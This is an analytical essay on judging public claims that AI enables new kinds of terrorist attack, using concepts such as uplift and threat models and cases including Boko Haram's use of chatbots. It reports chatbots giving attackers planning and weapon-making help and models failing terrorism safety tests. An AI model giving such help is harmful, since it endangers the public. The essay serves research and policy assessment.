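# Could AI make new kinds of terrorist attack possible? How governments and AI companies assess claims they cannot publish

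## The claim, and why the public cannot check it

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the companies that build them, along with security officials and researchers, warn that the models could help terrorists. Those who give this warning usually say that an AI system can, or soon will, let terrorists do something they could not do before, and that the details are too dangerous to release. Anyone who hears this has to decide how much to believe without seeing the evidence.

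In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a long account of how criminals, spies and others had misused them. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reported that, according to the company, even lone individuals can now create threats that "would not have been possible even a year ago". Anthropic's account describes hacking campaigns that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators", which means the work once needed a team, not that it was impossible. A politically motivated hacker, some thieves and a state spy ran those campaigns, and Anthropic did not call any of them terrorists. Warnings about terrorism get changed in the same way when they are retold, and often the public has no original to check them against.

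Terrorism here means violence or serious destruction, including through computers, by people who do not act for a state and who want to frighten a population or coerce a government for a political, religious or ideological cause. Legal definitions vary. Much of the public evidence about dangerous uses of AI falls outside this definition. For instance, the five biological cases in Anthropic's account concerned working scientists, most of them with some state backing, and the company did not assert that they intended harm. Such cases can show what a model does when experts use it, but they are weak evidence about terrorists.

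### Who makes the claim, and who judges it

AI companies have the most information because they hold the test results, the records of what customers typed, and the models themselves, including unreleased ones. To learn how state institutions in adversarial countries were using Claude, Anthropic's staff searched 30 days of activity, which nobody outside the company could have done. They found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

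AI companies have reasons both to raise alarm and to reassure. A warning makes the product look powerful and the company look responsible, and it helps the case for rules the company wants. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) urged governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results. But an alarming result can also delay a launch or frighten off customers. Companies also write the tests by which they judge themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The same model might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

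Security agencies have different evidence, which comes from informants, intercepted messages, seized phones and foreign partners. They are well placed to know who is trying to attack, but they may know little about a model that its maker has not let them examine. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), partly fill that gap by testing advanced models. An agency that misses an attack is blamed for years. The official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 lamented a "failure of imagination", and Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) relays an argument that draws the parallel with today's technology. The prospect of such blame pushes officials to warn too much, since a false alarm mostly harms other people. That harm can be very large. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons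 of Mass Destruction*, recalls that fear of terrorists with such weapons so preoccupied the Bush administration that the United States went to war in Iraq, while the terrorists of that era only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. The article's subtitle also mentions a possible "dystopian future", so this history does not guarantee that the next alarm will be false too.

Legislators can question witnesses, but they depend on what the witnesses choose to tell them. In October 2026 a witness from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told British members of parliament "I cannot assure the committee" (Constantin 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). The witness was talking about AI systems escaping human control, not terrorism, but the exchange is typical of hearings, which produce admissions but no data that anyone could analyse. Auditors can do some testing of their own, as the US Government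 Accountability Office (GAO) did with public chatbots (Dille 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Both groups have incentives to report problems. Politicians win attention by raising an alarm and risk blame if they ignored one, while auditors build their reputations by finding faults, and audits that find none seldom make the news.

Outside researchers mostly see what any customer sees, plus what they can gather from interviews, court files and experiments. A few are invited to see more, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with their hosts. Grants and press coverage reward striking results, though not always alarming ones. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, takes the calmer view that AI "will not transform terrorism overnight" and will more probably make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation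 and planning easier, while also strengthening counterterrorism tools.

A party with an interest in a claim can still be right. Knowing that interest mainly helps readers decide how much weight to give a statement published without its evidence. A company that reports a danger even though doing so hurts its sales, or an agency that admits it overestimated a threat, deserves more trust than one whose announcement serves its own interests.

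### Uplift, baseline, threat model and safeguards

Suppose someone who has never baked wants to make a three-tier wedding cake. The baseline is what that person could achieve with cookbooks, a search engine, older software and help from a relative. Uplift is the improvement when the same person also has an AI system. As an invented example, if 30 in 100 beginners succeed without AI and 36 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 6 in 100. Showing that a chatbot can produce a flawless recipe does not measure uplift. The 36 alone does not measure it either, because most of those bakers would have succeeded anyway.

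Anthropic uses the word a little differently in its September account, to mean the extra harm an attacker does by using AI, and looks at speed, scale and depth. That definition suits investigators looking back at a crime. It fits a warning about the future less well, because the harm has not happened yet. Even in hindsight, investigators can only estimate the harm the attacker would have done without AI.

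A threat model is a description of who would attack, with what resources, by what broad steps, and where AI would help. For the cake, it might describe a beginner with a home oven and one free weekend, and the steps from choosing a recipe to delivering the cake to the venue. AI would help a lot with the recipe and the timetable, but hardly at all with carrying the cake up the stairs. The answer changes if the baker is a pastry chef, who needs no recipe but might save hours on planning.

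Judgements about weapons shift in the same way. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Yet when it released Opus 4, Anthropic switched on extra protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which it described as a precaution. It was mainly concerned about novices trying to recreate known weapons. Both judgements can be sound because they concern different people attempting different things. A warning that "terrorists" could use a model could refer to either group.

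Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The model may be trained to refuse a request, a separate filter may screen questions and answers, and the company may ban the user's account. Companies and government testers sometimes test a model with its safeguards off to find out the most it can do, but ordinary customers do not have that version. Anyone who makes a claim about a model's danger therefore needs to specify which version the testers used.

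### Knowing, saying, acting and attempting

People who argue about AI and terrorism often treat four claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that a model can produce correct information, that it will give that information to a user, that a person can act on it, and that a terrorist will try.

Testers usually measure a model's knowledge with exam questions, but a good score may not even mean that the model can do harder tasks itself. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes) reports that AISI found models had improved on biology questions, while the ones it tested still struggled to complete a design task from end to end. Many public warnings are only about knowledge. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information an AI system uses to make a vaccine can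 also "create a bioweapon". Whether a model would give that information to a stranger, and what the stranger could do with it, are separate questions.

Safeguards can stop a model from giving out information it has, so a high examination score does not predict what a customer will get. A model can also give a detailed and confident answer that is wrong, so getting an answer does not show that the model has accurate information. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five AI models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to disrupt terrorist use of the internet. This finding is about which answers models will give. It is good reason to doubt the safeguards of the models that failed, but it does not show how much their answers would have helped anyone.

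Carrying out an attack takes money, equipment, time, practical skill and the luck not to attract attention. The direct way to measure how much AI adds is to watch people attempt a comparable task with and without it. Some researchers argue instead from the answers that models give. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* presents examples of such guidance and concludes that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". The examples show what models say, so a conclusion about what users could do also depends on the premise that good instructions remove most of the difficulty. If the main obstacle is skill that people acquire only through laboratory work, the examples support a much weaker conclusion.

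An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out. Anthropic concedes that evaluations provide evidence of capability but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use that capability to develop biological weapons in the real world. Evidence about attempts comes from fieldwork, trials and intelligence. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that Boko Haram, the jihadist group from Nigeria, has integrated AI into its combat and day-to-day operations. This is strong evidence that some terrorists are interested in the technology, but it does not establish that AI has given the group a kind of weapon it lacked. Groups can pursue a weapon for a long time without being able to make an effective one, as did those in Hummel's history that experimented with weapons of mass destruction and got only crude results. The lack of past attempts at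 a particular kind of attack is also poor evidence that a model could not help the first terrorist who tries it.

### Why ordinary checking fails

In most sciences, anyone who doubts a result can use the published method and data to repeat the work, and a result that others repeatedly fail to reproduce loses credibility. To repeat a test of whether an AI model gives dangerous help, an outsider would need the questions, the answers, the scoring rules and the same version of the model with the same safeguards. But publishing the questions and answers might give a would-be attacker the material that worried the testers. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk of harm from publishing true information. If the details are withheld, outsiders can judge the conclusion only by the reputation of whoever reached it.

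Governments and companies also withhold information for reasons other than danger. Agencies protect informants, and companies protect trade secrets. In its biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, the countries, and the biological agents and techniques involved, explaining that the people concerned were working scientists whom exposure could harm. That is a decent reason, but when a document doesn't explain an omission, readers can't tell whether the missing information is dangerous, would reveal a source, or would embarrass the publisher.

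A company can ask trusted outsiders to review its claim, which helps up to a point. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz names two experts who reviewed the company's account before its release. One of them, the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber, described the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Weber went further than the company did, and the public cannot tell which reading the evidence supports. Reviewing a finished report is also a weaker check than examining the records behind it.

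The remaining option is to publish a statement vague enough to be safe, but such statements are hard to test. Britain's national terrorism threat level stood at "severe" in May 2026, which ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) defines as "an attack is highly likely". Only the highest of the five levels, "critical", mentions a time frame, and that is just "the near future". A year without an attack would therefore not prove "severe" wrong. The head of MI5, the British domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). His warning is even harder to test, since it is hard to think of any event that would contradict it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) sets out nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur,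 so that others can hold the researchers to them. However, these predictions can be properly tested only when the first attack happens.

Warnings can also change the risk they describe. If a company tightens its safeguards after a warning and no attack follows, the public cannot tell whether the warning was mistaken or the safeguards prevented an attack. The absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, and sceptics too would need the withheld results to show that it is.

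## What would make an attack new

A warning that AI will make new attacks possible can be untestable even when none of it is secret, because "new" can mean at least three things. An attack may be new to the world, new to the kind of actor attempting it, or new in scale, speed or cost. Evidence that settles whether an attack is new in one sense can be irrelevant to another, so assessors first need to find out which sense the speaker means.

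### Three senses of novelty

An attack is new to the world if nobody, including any state, has carried it out before. To support a claim that AI made such an attack possible, someone has to compare the method with the historical record and show that the AI system contributed something specialists did not already know. A single earlier example refutes the claim. Claims about the future are harder to test, because "AI could invent a new weapon" could still be true however many years pass without it happening. The fairest test is to have experts work on the problem with the model and let other experts judge the results. Repeated failure would be evidence against the claim for that model, but not for later ones. Because states keep their weapons programmes secret, anyone who calls an attack new can only mean that it does not appear in the records they have seen.

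An attack may also be new because it combines old methods. The attacks of September 11, 2001 combined two established methods, aircraft hijacking and suicide terrorism, as Subrahmanian and Daniel Byman point out in their brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Analysts who looked up each method separately would have found many precedents and could have concluded that there was nothing new to worry about.

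An attack is new for a type of actor if states or trained specialists have managed it but nobody like the person in the threat model has. The best evidence for this is an uplift trial in which people who resemble that actor complete the hard steps with AI and fail without it. An earlier case in which a similar actor succeeded without AI would refute the claim, as would a trial in which the people with AI did no better than the rest. Whether an attack counts as new depends on how the speaker describes the actor. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members included many scientists and engineers, sought biological weapons and had limited success long before chatbots existed. A warning that AI could let one untrained person make such weapons therefore describes something new, while a warning that it could let "a non-state group" work on them does not.

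The third sense covers people who use AI to do what they could already do, but more often, faster or more cheaply. To support this claim, someone needs counts from before and after the group started using AI, and a reason to think that AI caused the change rather than extra money or members. The claim fails if groups that don't use AI show the same growth. Because almost any improvement makes an attack "new" in this sense, whoever makes the claim should say in advance how large a change would matter. The hacking campaigns that Anthropic described in September 2026 fit this sense if they are compared with the work of skilled teams that could have run them a year earlier, but they are new to the actor if the comparison is with a lone individual.

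### How terrorist groups take up technology

Researchers who study terrorist innovation do not usually require an innovation to be new to the world. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, uses the terrorism scholar Adam Dolnik's definition, under which a group innovates when it adopts a tactic or technology it has not used before, or improves one it already has. Groups rarely invent anything, so a finding that terrorists are innovative may mean only that they bought a product that was already on sale. An idea also counts only once it is fully implemented, so a group that plans an attack it cannot carry out has not innovated.

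Most terrorist groups are conservative about weapons. According to Subrahmanian and Byman, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A failed experiment wastes money and time a group can't spare, embarrasses it, and gives the police more chances to notice it. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's paper for the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, summarises Audrey Kurth Cronin's work on which technologies violent extremists adopt. They tend to be cheap, easy to get, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. Cronin's history goes back to dynamite, which spread because it was cheap and very useful. A War on the Rocks review of her book stresses that diffusion proved as critical as invention. Consumer chatbots meet most of Cronin's conditions, which is a good reason to expect terrorists to use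 them but little help in predicting what they will use them for.

Groups also copy each other. *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations* (Gill, Horgan, Hunter and colleagues, 2013) describes terrorist groups as both imitative and innovative, and notes that scholars have modelled the imitation far more thoroughly than the creativity. Dass traces how armed groups in Syria, Yemen, Somalia and elsewhere followed the Islamic State in setting up drone programmes. Copying took more than watching videos, even though anyone can buy a drone with instructions included. In late 2024 the Islamic State's central organisation sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin to teach its West African affiliate to operate drones.

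The trainers had what researchers call tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, unlike the explicit knowledge in a manual. An example is knowing what to do when the result doesn't look like the picture. Broekaert and Clarke cite research by Michael Kenney that rates such practical experience as far more valuable to terrorists than abstract technical knowledge. Their example of a group losing this knowledge is the Islamic State, which had built increasingly lethal vehicle bombs through trial and error. The bombs' quality fell towards the end of the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had been killed.

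Alarmists and sceptics both cite the Islamic State's drones. Dass dates the group's first use of drones, for surveillance and propaganda films, to 2014. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, records the first deaths from one of its armed drones in October 2016. By spring 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 aerial bombing attacks a month in Iraq and Syria, and the American general in charge of special operations called the drones the most daunting problem of 2016. Reported sightings then dropped, to seven in September 2017. States had flown armed drones for years, so what was new was a group doing it without a state sponsor, and then doing it so often.

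The engineering was fairly simple, but the organisation behind it was complex. The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, some through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. It centralised manufacturing, and Rassler judges that planning for the bombing campaign probably began at least a year before it. The group also held territory to work in, recruited people with scientific training, ran a dedicated drone unit and kept records. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* announced the release of 21 internal documents, recovered in Mosul, on how the group managed the programme.

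In 2014, several sceptics saw no threat in hobby drones. Broekaert and Clarke quote the terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross admitting that he and many other analysts had dismissed early concerns. They had imagined terrorists flying drones the way the American military did and having them shot down, but the militants adapted small commercial drones instead. Forecasters have also overestimated threats, for example in assessments of virtual and augmented reality that, according to Broekaert and Clarke, ignored how the Islamic State actually adopts technology.

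### The argument that the threat is overstated

The most developed sceptical argument of 2026 begins with affordance theory. The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A tree, for example, may offer food, a lookout or an escape from predators. A technology's affordances are what it lets its users do, whether or not its designers intended it. They also depend on the user, so a list of a model's abilities doesn't show what terrorists can do with it. A false affordance is something a tool seems to offer but doesn't, as when a chatbot gives a confident wrong answer.

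From there the argument runs through several premises.

1. Terrorists take up a technology when its capability, availability and effect suit them, so analysts should judge it on those three counts and not by scenarios they can imagine.
2. AI is widely available, mostly cheap and easy to use, though less so in some of the places where terrorism is worst. In 2025 only about 13 percent of people in Chad were online.
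3. Its demonstrated capability is efficiency. It speeds up propaganda and research on targets, which terrorists could already do with ordinary software. Hardly any research shows a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a previously unknown method of attack, and chemical, biological or radiological weapons still demand a great deal of skill.
4. Its effect is limited. More propaganda does not mean more recruits, because people ignore or resist most of what they read, and everyone else is producing more content too.
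5. Historically, terrorists have been quick to use new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but for the violence itself they have preferred whatever is cheap and at hand.

The conclusion is that people often overstate the risk. This diverts money and attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from more likely attacks. Repeated warnings can also make a danger seem more plausible simply because everyone has heard of it.

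The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that AI makes attacks new in speed and cost but nobody has shown the other two kinds of novelty. This seems accurate as a description of the public record, but the record is incomplete. Broekaert and Clarke note that many foiled plots never become public, and they think the small number of documented cases reflects what outsiders can see rather than how much is going on. The fifth premise generalises from the past, and the Islamic State's drones fit it only partly, because they were cheap and readily available but still surprised the most powerful air force in the world. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a warning based only on a scenario, but a weaker reason to think the scenario cannot happen.

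Subrahmanian and Byman accept much of this, and agree that many warnings rest on imagined worst cases rather than on anything terrorists have done. They expect a modest rise in the competence of lower-level actors, not a wave of sophisticated attacks. But they disagree with the sceptics about rare catastrophes. Most terrorist groups, even very brutal ones, have supporters they do not want to kill, which makes an uncontrollable disease a poor weapon for them. Cults and people who simply want mass death have no such supporters to protect. Subrahmanian and Byman conclude that small probabilities of catastrophe "justify sustained vigilance". This judgement about how much to prepare does not depend on showing that AI has already changed anything.

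Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar position by separating plausible uses of AI from possible ones. They call a use plausible when it fits how the Islamic State has behaved so far: supporters experiment, the organisation endorses what works, and the technology removes some tedious obstacle. On that basis they expect more propaganda and more would-be attackers asking chatbots for advice. They class an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack with CBRN weapons as a "gray swan", an unlikely event that analysts can foresee. They distinguish these from "black swans", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for shocks that nothing in past experience points to, and consider September 11 the archetype. They think AI worsens the likely cases only moderately, and the worst cases more.

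The idea of a black swan is a useful reminder to keep some resources in reserve, but it can't support a warning about a particular attack. Once an official describes a specific attack, it is no longer a black swan, and the official needs the same evidence as anyone else.

### If AI supplies the missing skill

All three positions rely on terrorists' past behaviour, which is a serious weakness. Groups stuck to guns and simple bombs partly because they lacked people with the skills to do anything harder. If an AI system can supply those skills, past behaviour is a poor guide to future attacks. Subrahmanian and Byman themselves say that AI lets less-trained people do things once reserved for experts, and they cite assessments that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained specialists at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

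A beginner who runs into a problem that the manual doesn't mention gets stuck, but a chatbot can help them troubleshoot if they describe what went wrong. Some of what researchers have called tacit knowledge may be knowledge that could be put into words, but that nobody had written down or no expert was available to explain when it was needed. How much of it fits that description is an empirical question that cannot be settled by studies of older manuals and websites.

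Even with perfect advice, however, an attacker still needs materials and equipment. Some skills take repeated practice, and a beginner may not notice the detail an expert would need in order to help. Complicated operations also need money and people who trust each other. Many attackers fail on the day because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, problems that Subrahmanian and Byman say AI cannot eliminate. The Islamic State's drone programme had suppliers, workshops and territory, which a chatbot would not have replaced.

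A person who can consult a chatbot may need fewer accomplices, and accomplices are one of the main ways that plots come to light. Drawing on Jacob Shapiro's work, Broekaert and Clarke suggest that chatbots may ease the trade-off terrorists face between staying hidden and getting organised. A company can notice suspicious conversations on its own service, but not on a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

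An example with invented numbers shows why both sides can feel vindicated. Suppose an attack has five requirements, and a would-be attacker has an even chance of meeting each, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all five is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If AI makes one of them certain, the chance doubles to 1 in 16, or about 6 percent, but the attacker would still fail about 94 percent of the time. If the attacker cannot obtain the necessary materials, the chance is zero whether or not AI helps with the other requirements.

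The reply to the sceptics is therefore strongest where skill was the main thing attackers lacked. The clearest case is attacks carried out through computers, where the software can do much of the work and there may be no materials to obtain. The reply also applies to a group that has money, premises and some trained members but lacks one kind of expertise. It is weakest for an isolated beginner with no equipment, who is often the example used in public warnings.

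### A checklist for public claims

Five questions are enough to sort most claims.

1. In which of the three senses is the attack supposed to be new?
2. Who would carry it out, with what resources?
3. What would AI add to what that person could do anyway?
4. Has anyone observed the decisive step, in a real case or a realistic test, and can anyone other than the speaker confirm it?
5. What finding would show that the claim is wrong?

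A claim is credible if it has clear answers to the first three questions and some independent confirmation for the fourth. It is plausible but untested if the actor and the steps are clear and nothing known rules them out, though nobody has publicly demonstrated the decisive step. It is speculative if the speaker names no particular actor or comparison, or if the claim depends on a step that nobody has shown to be possible. A claim with no answer to the last question is also speculative, whatever its other merits. These labels rate the public evidence, so a speculative claim may still be true.

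Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, made two claims in a speech on October 13, 2026 that can be checked against the list. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), one is that MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. This would be new in speed or cost at most. The actors are real people whom MI5 has investigated, and the baseline is a search engine. MI5 has not published the evidence, but similar behaviour has been reported elsewhere, including in an Indian charge sheet and an Austrian arrest. One court file showing that a suspect had merely asked a chatbot for directions would weaken the claim, and a series of them would refute it. It is credible that would-be attackers are using AI this way, but McCallum said only that they were trying to improve, so whether it made them any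 more dangerous remains open.

McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) adds that, by McCallum's account, this has not yet happened, and that one worry is that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift". The first claim is that less skilled people could produce a weapon that specialists already know how to make, which would be new to the actor. This is plausible because the mechanism is clear, and trials could test it, but there is no public evidence of such a person completing the whole process. The second claim is that terrorists could create a pathogen that has never existed, which would be new to the world. This is speculative on the public evidence, since the reported claim doesn't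 identify an actor, describe the steps or compare the result with what experts can do unaided. MI5 may know more, and could move the claim up the list without publishing any method by letting qualified outsiders see the evidence and say which of the five questions it answers.

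## What terrorists are known to have done with AI

In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, published a report on how they had worked in 2023. It included a passage on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. According to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, Hall saw no basis for changing the law to deal with "purely theoretical use cases" and said the absence of AI-enabled attacks could suggest the issue was overblown.

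Hall expected AI to help terrorists with propaganda and planning, but thought the gains "may be incremental rather than dramatic" and would matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. Anyone trying to make biological or chemical agents would still need expertise and a laboratory. He also guessed that groups such as al-Qaeda, which prize authentic messages from their leaders, might avoid AI propaganda, while extreme right-wing forums would enjoy it.

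The factual part of this was already out of date when the report came out, because police in Las Vegas had announced that a man who blew up a car there in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning. There are now more than 30 public cases of attackers or plotters using AI, so its use is no longer theoretical. It is harder to establish whether AI made any of these people more dangerous, and few of those who documented the cases set out to do so.

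### Counting the cases

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release issued on July 1, counts more than 30 cases in the organisation's incident tracker, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker includes only publicly known incidents where someone used AI as an "operational assistant", and it covers violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism. The release does not explain whether a police allegation is enough, whether a single question to a chatbot counts as assistance, or whether the deaths include the attackers' own.

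Because the tracker includes mass violence, some of its cases may not be terrorism. Deaths "linked" to AI are deaths in attacks where the attacker had used AI, and the victims might have died even if the attacker had not used it. The tracker is good evidence that attackers use many different AI products, but it does not show how many deaths AI caused. The benchmark announced in the same release does not show this either, because it tests how models answer rather than what attackers did.

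The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published a narrower review in October 2026, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which excludes propaganda and covers only Europe and North America. It identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. Its first example is a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but have released few other details, so it is unclear whether the chatbot supplied anything important. The ICCT's cases probably overlap with those in the tracker, so adding the two totals would count some cases twice.

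The ICCT study describes AI as quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activity. A month earlier, *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found the overall threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Two researchers worked on both studies, and the findings are compatible because terrorists can adopt a tool widely without carrying out more or deadlier attacks. However, most of the 41 reports date from 2025, so those can't reflect changes in 2026.

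Europol, the EU's police agency, recorded 58 terrorist attacks in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use*. The plots the ICCT listed span nearly two years and two continents. The definitions differ too much for a meaningful percentage, but plots known to involve AI appear to be a small part of the total.

Plots involving AI also appear to be increasing. Researchers at the publication Militant Wire, who keep a database of such plots, saw a notable rise during 2025 (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Some rise was likely as chatbot use spread, even if AI didn't help attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of people of a typical attacker's age who used chatbots rose from 10% to 50% in two years. If attackers resemble their peers, the share of them with a chatbot history would also grow fivefold. Detectives who have found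 one such history will also look for one on the next suspect's phone, so they may identify more cases.

### Propaganda and individual plots

A rough scale for AI's role makes the cases easier to judge. AI was necessary if the attack, or a decisive step in it, would have failed without it. It was helpful if the attackers could have managed without it, but more slowly, less well or with more people. It was merely present if nothing suggests that it changed the result.

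Propaganda is among the oldest uses terrorists have made of AI. In its first study of the subject, Tech Against Terrorism examined 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist spaces online, and judged that people were mainly using AI to speed up their own work. According to ADF Magazine (2026), which the US military's Africa Command publishes, the Islamic State released a guide in 2023 to using generative AI securely. A media group associated with al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop in February 2024, which counts against Hall's guess that al-Qaeda would avoid AI.

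GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the AI-generated news anchor of the Islamic State's Khorasan branch attracted attention in 2024 but did not become an established method. Conventional audio, video and image production remained the main way of making extremist content. AI saved labour for the groups making this content, but they had been producing videos and magazines for years without it.

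In the 2025 plots, Militant Wire found people using AI to learn, to picture the attack they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation. My Privacy Blog's *The dark side of conversational AI*, a secondary account that cites police and court papers, describes two American cases from that year that give an idea of the range. The Las Vegas attacker, a decorated Special Forces soldier, used ChatGPT and other AI tools to look up practical matters. He already had years of military training, and a search engine could probably have answered most of his questions, though AI may have saved him some time.

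In the second case, a bomber in California used an AI chat application to research explosives shortly before an accomplice came to his house. The attack injured four people and killed only the bomber, so a count of linked deaths includes this case only if it counts attackers. The court papers are good evidence that he asked the application about explosives, but they don't establish that he needed its answers, and he also had human help. The public evidence therefore supports calling the AI "helpful" at most.

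A car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed and injured people in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency says that the accused, whom it links to al-Qaeda, got weapon-making instructions from ChatGPT. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism's work also connects the group's use of ChatGPT to bomb-making research before the explosion. OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the misuse "directly contributed" to the blast, but that summary is labelled as AI-written, and at least some of the research it describes was about other kinds of weapon. If the investigators are right, AI helped the group's weapons work in general. A trial might settle whether any of ChatGPT's answers were used in the car bomb.

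GNET judged that none of the early cases then public appeared to involve capabilities that would have been difficult to get by other means, and that at least two of the three it discussed may not have been terrorism. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, held a similar view of terrorists' use of AI more broadly. In remarks that ADF Magazine quoted in early 2026, he described them as using it "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities". Hadley has good reason to want people to take the problem seriously, which makes his moderate judgement more persuasive.

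### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Nigeria. Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members of Boko Haram in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. She published a study in July 2026 and wrote about the findings for the website Lawfare that December. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study consisted of 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in north-east Nigeria. She averaged about two interviews per person, so she could check whether their stories had changed. Few outsiders could have got these interviews. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), circulated by an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland, quotes Juelich as saying that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still had to do a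 lot of trust-building.

The former members told her they had begun using AI years earlier. Both of the movement's main factions, including the Islamic State's West African affiliate, used it to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons, keep their operations secret and review missions afterwards. They used ordinary commercial products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In the passage ADF Magazine quotes from the study, Juelich describes this use as institutionalised, with specialised units and internal training. This contradicts Hall's expectation that lone attackers would benefit most. An organisation can appoint someone to learn the tool and teach the others.

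One former fighter explained the appeal of AI: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)). If that is right, it matters a great deal, because groups usually build up tacit knowledge through trial and error, and a group that could avoid some of the errors would lose fewer of its experts. But the remark is one user's opinion, and users can misjudge how much AI helps them, as some office workers do when they are sure that a chatbot has made them faster.

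Interviews can show what people did and why, but they are a poor way to measure the result. Former members may exaggerate to seem important or play down their own part, and they can describe only the period before they left. The West African affiliate also received drone trainers from the Islamic State, so if its attacks improved after they arrived, AI is only one possible reason. An analyst with reliable dates for when particular units adopted AI could compare the change in their failed attacks and accidents with that of units that adopted it later, but nobody has published such a comparison.

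Boko Haram members said that AI was helpful in several parts of the organisation over a long period. But the group was killing people on a large scale long before it had chatbots, so it is hard to argue that AI was necessary. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that the uplift may be limited to planning and troubleshooting for now, and notes that Juelich acknowledges her study's limitations. For the future, Juelich worries about the combination of enthusiasm for AI and openness to mass-casualty weapons.

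### The weapons cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse, which contains the hacking and biology cases, also describes six efforts involving conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Most of the people involved appear to be defence researchers, contractors or buyers, and Anthropic does not describe any of the six as terrorism.

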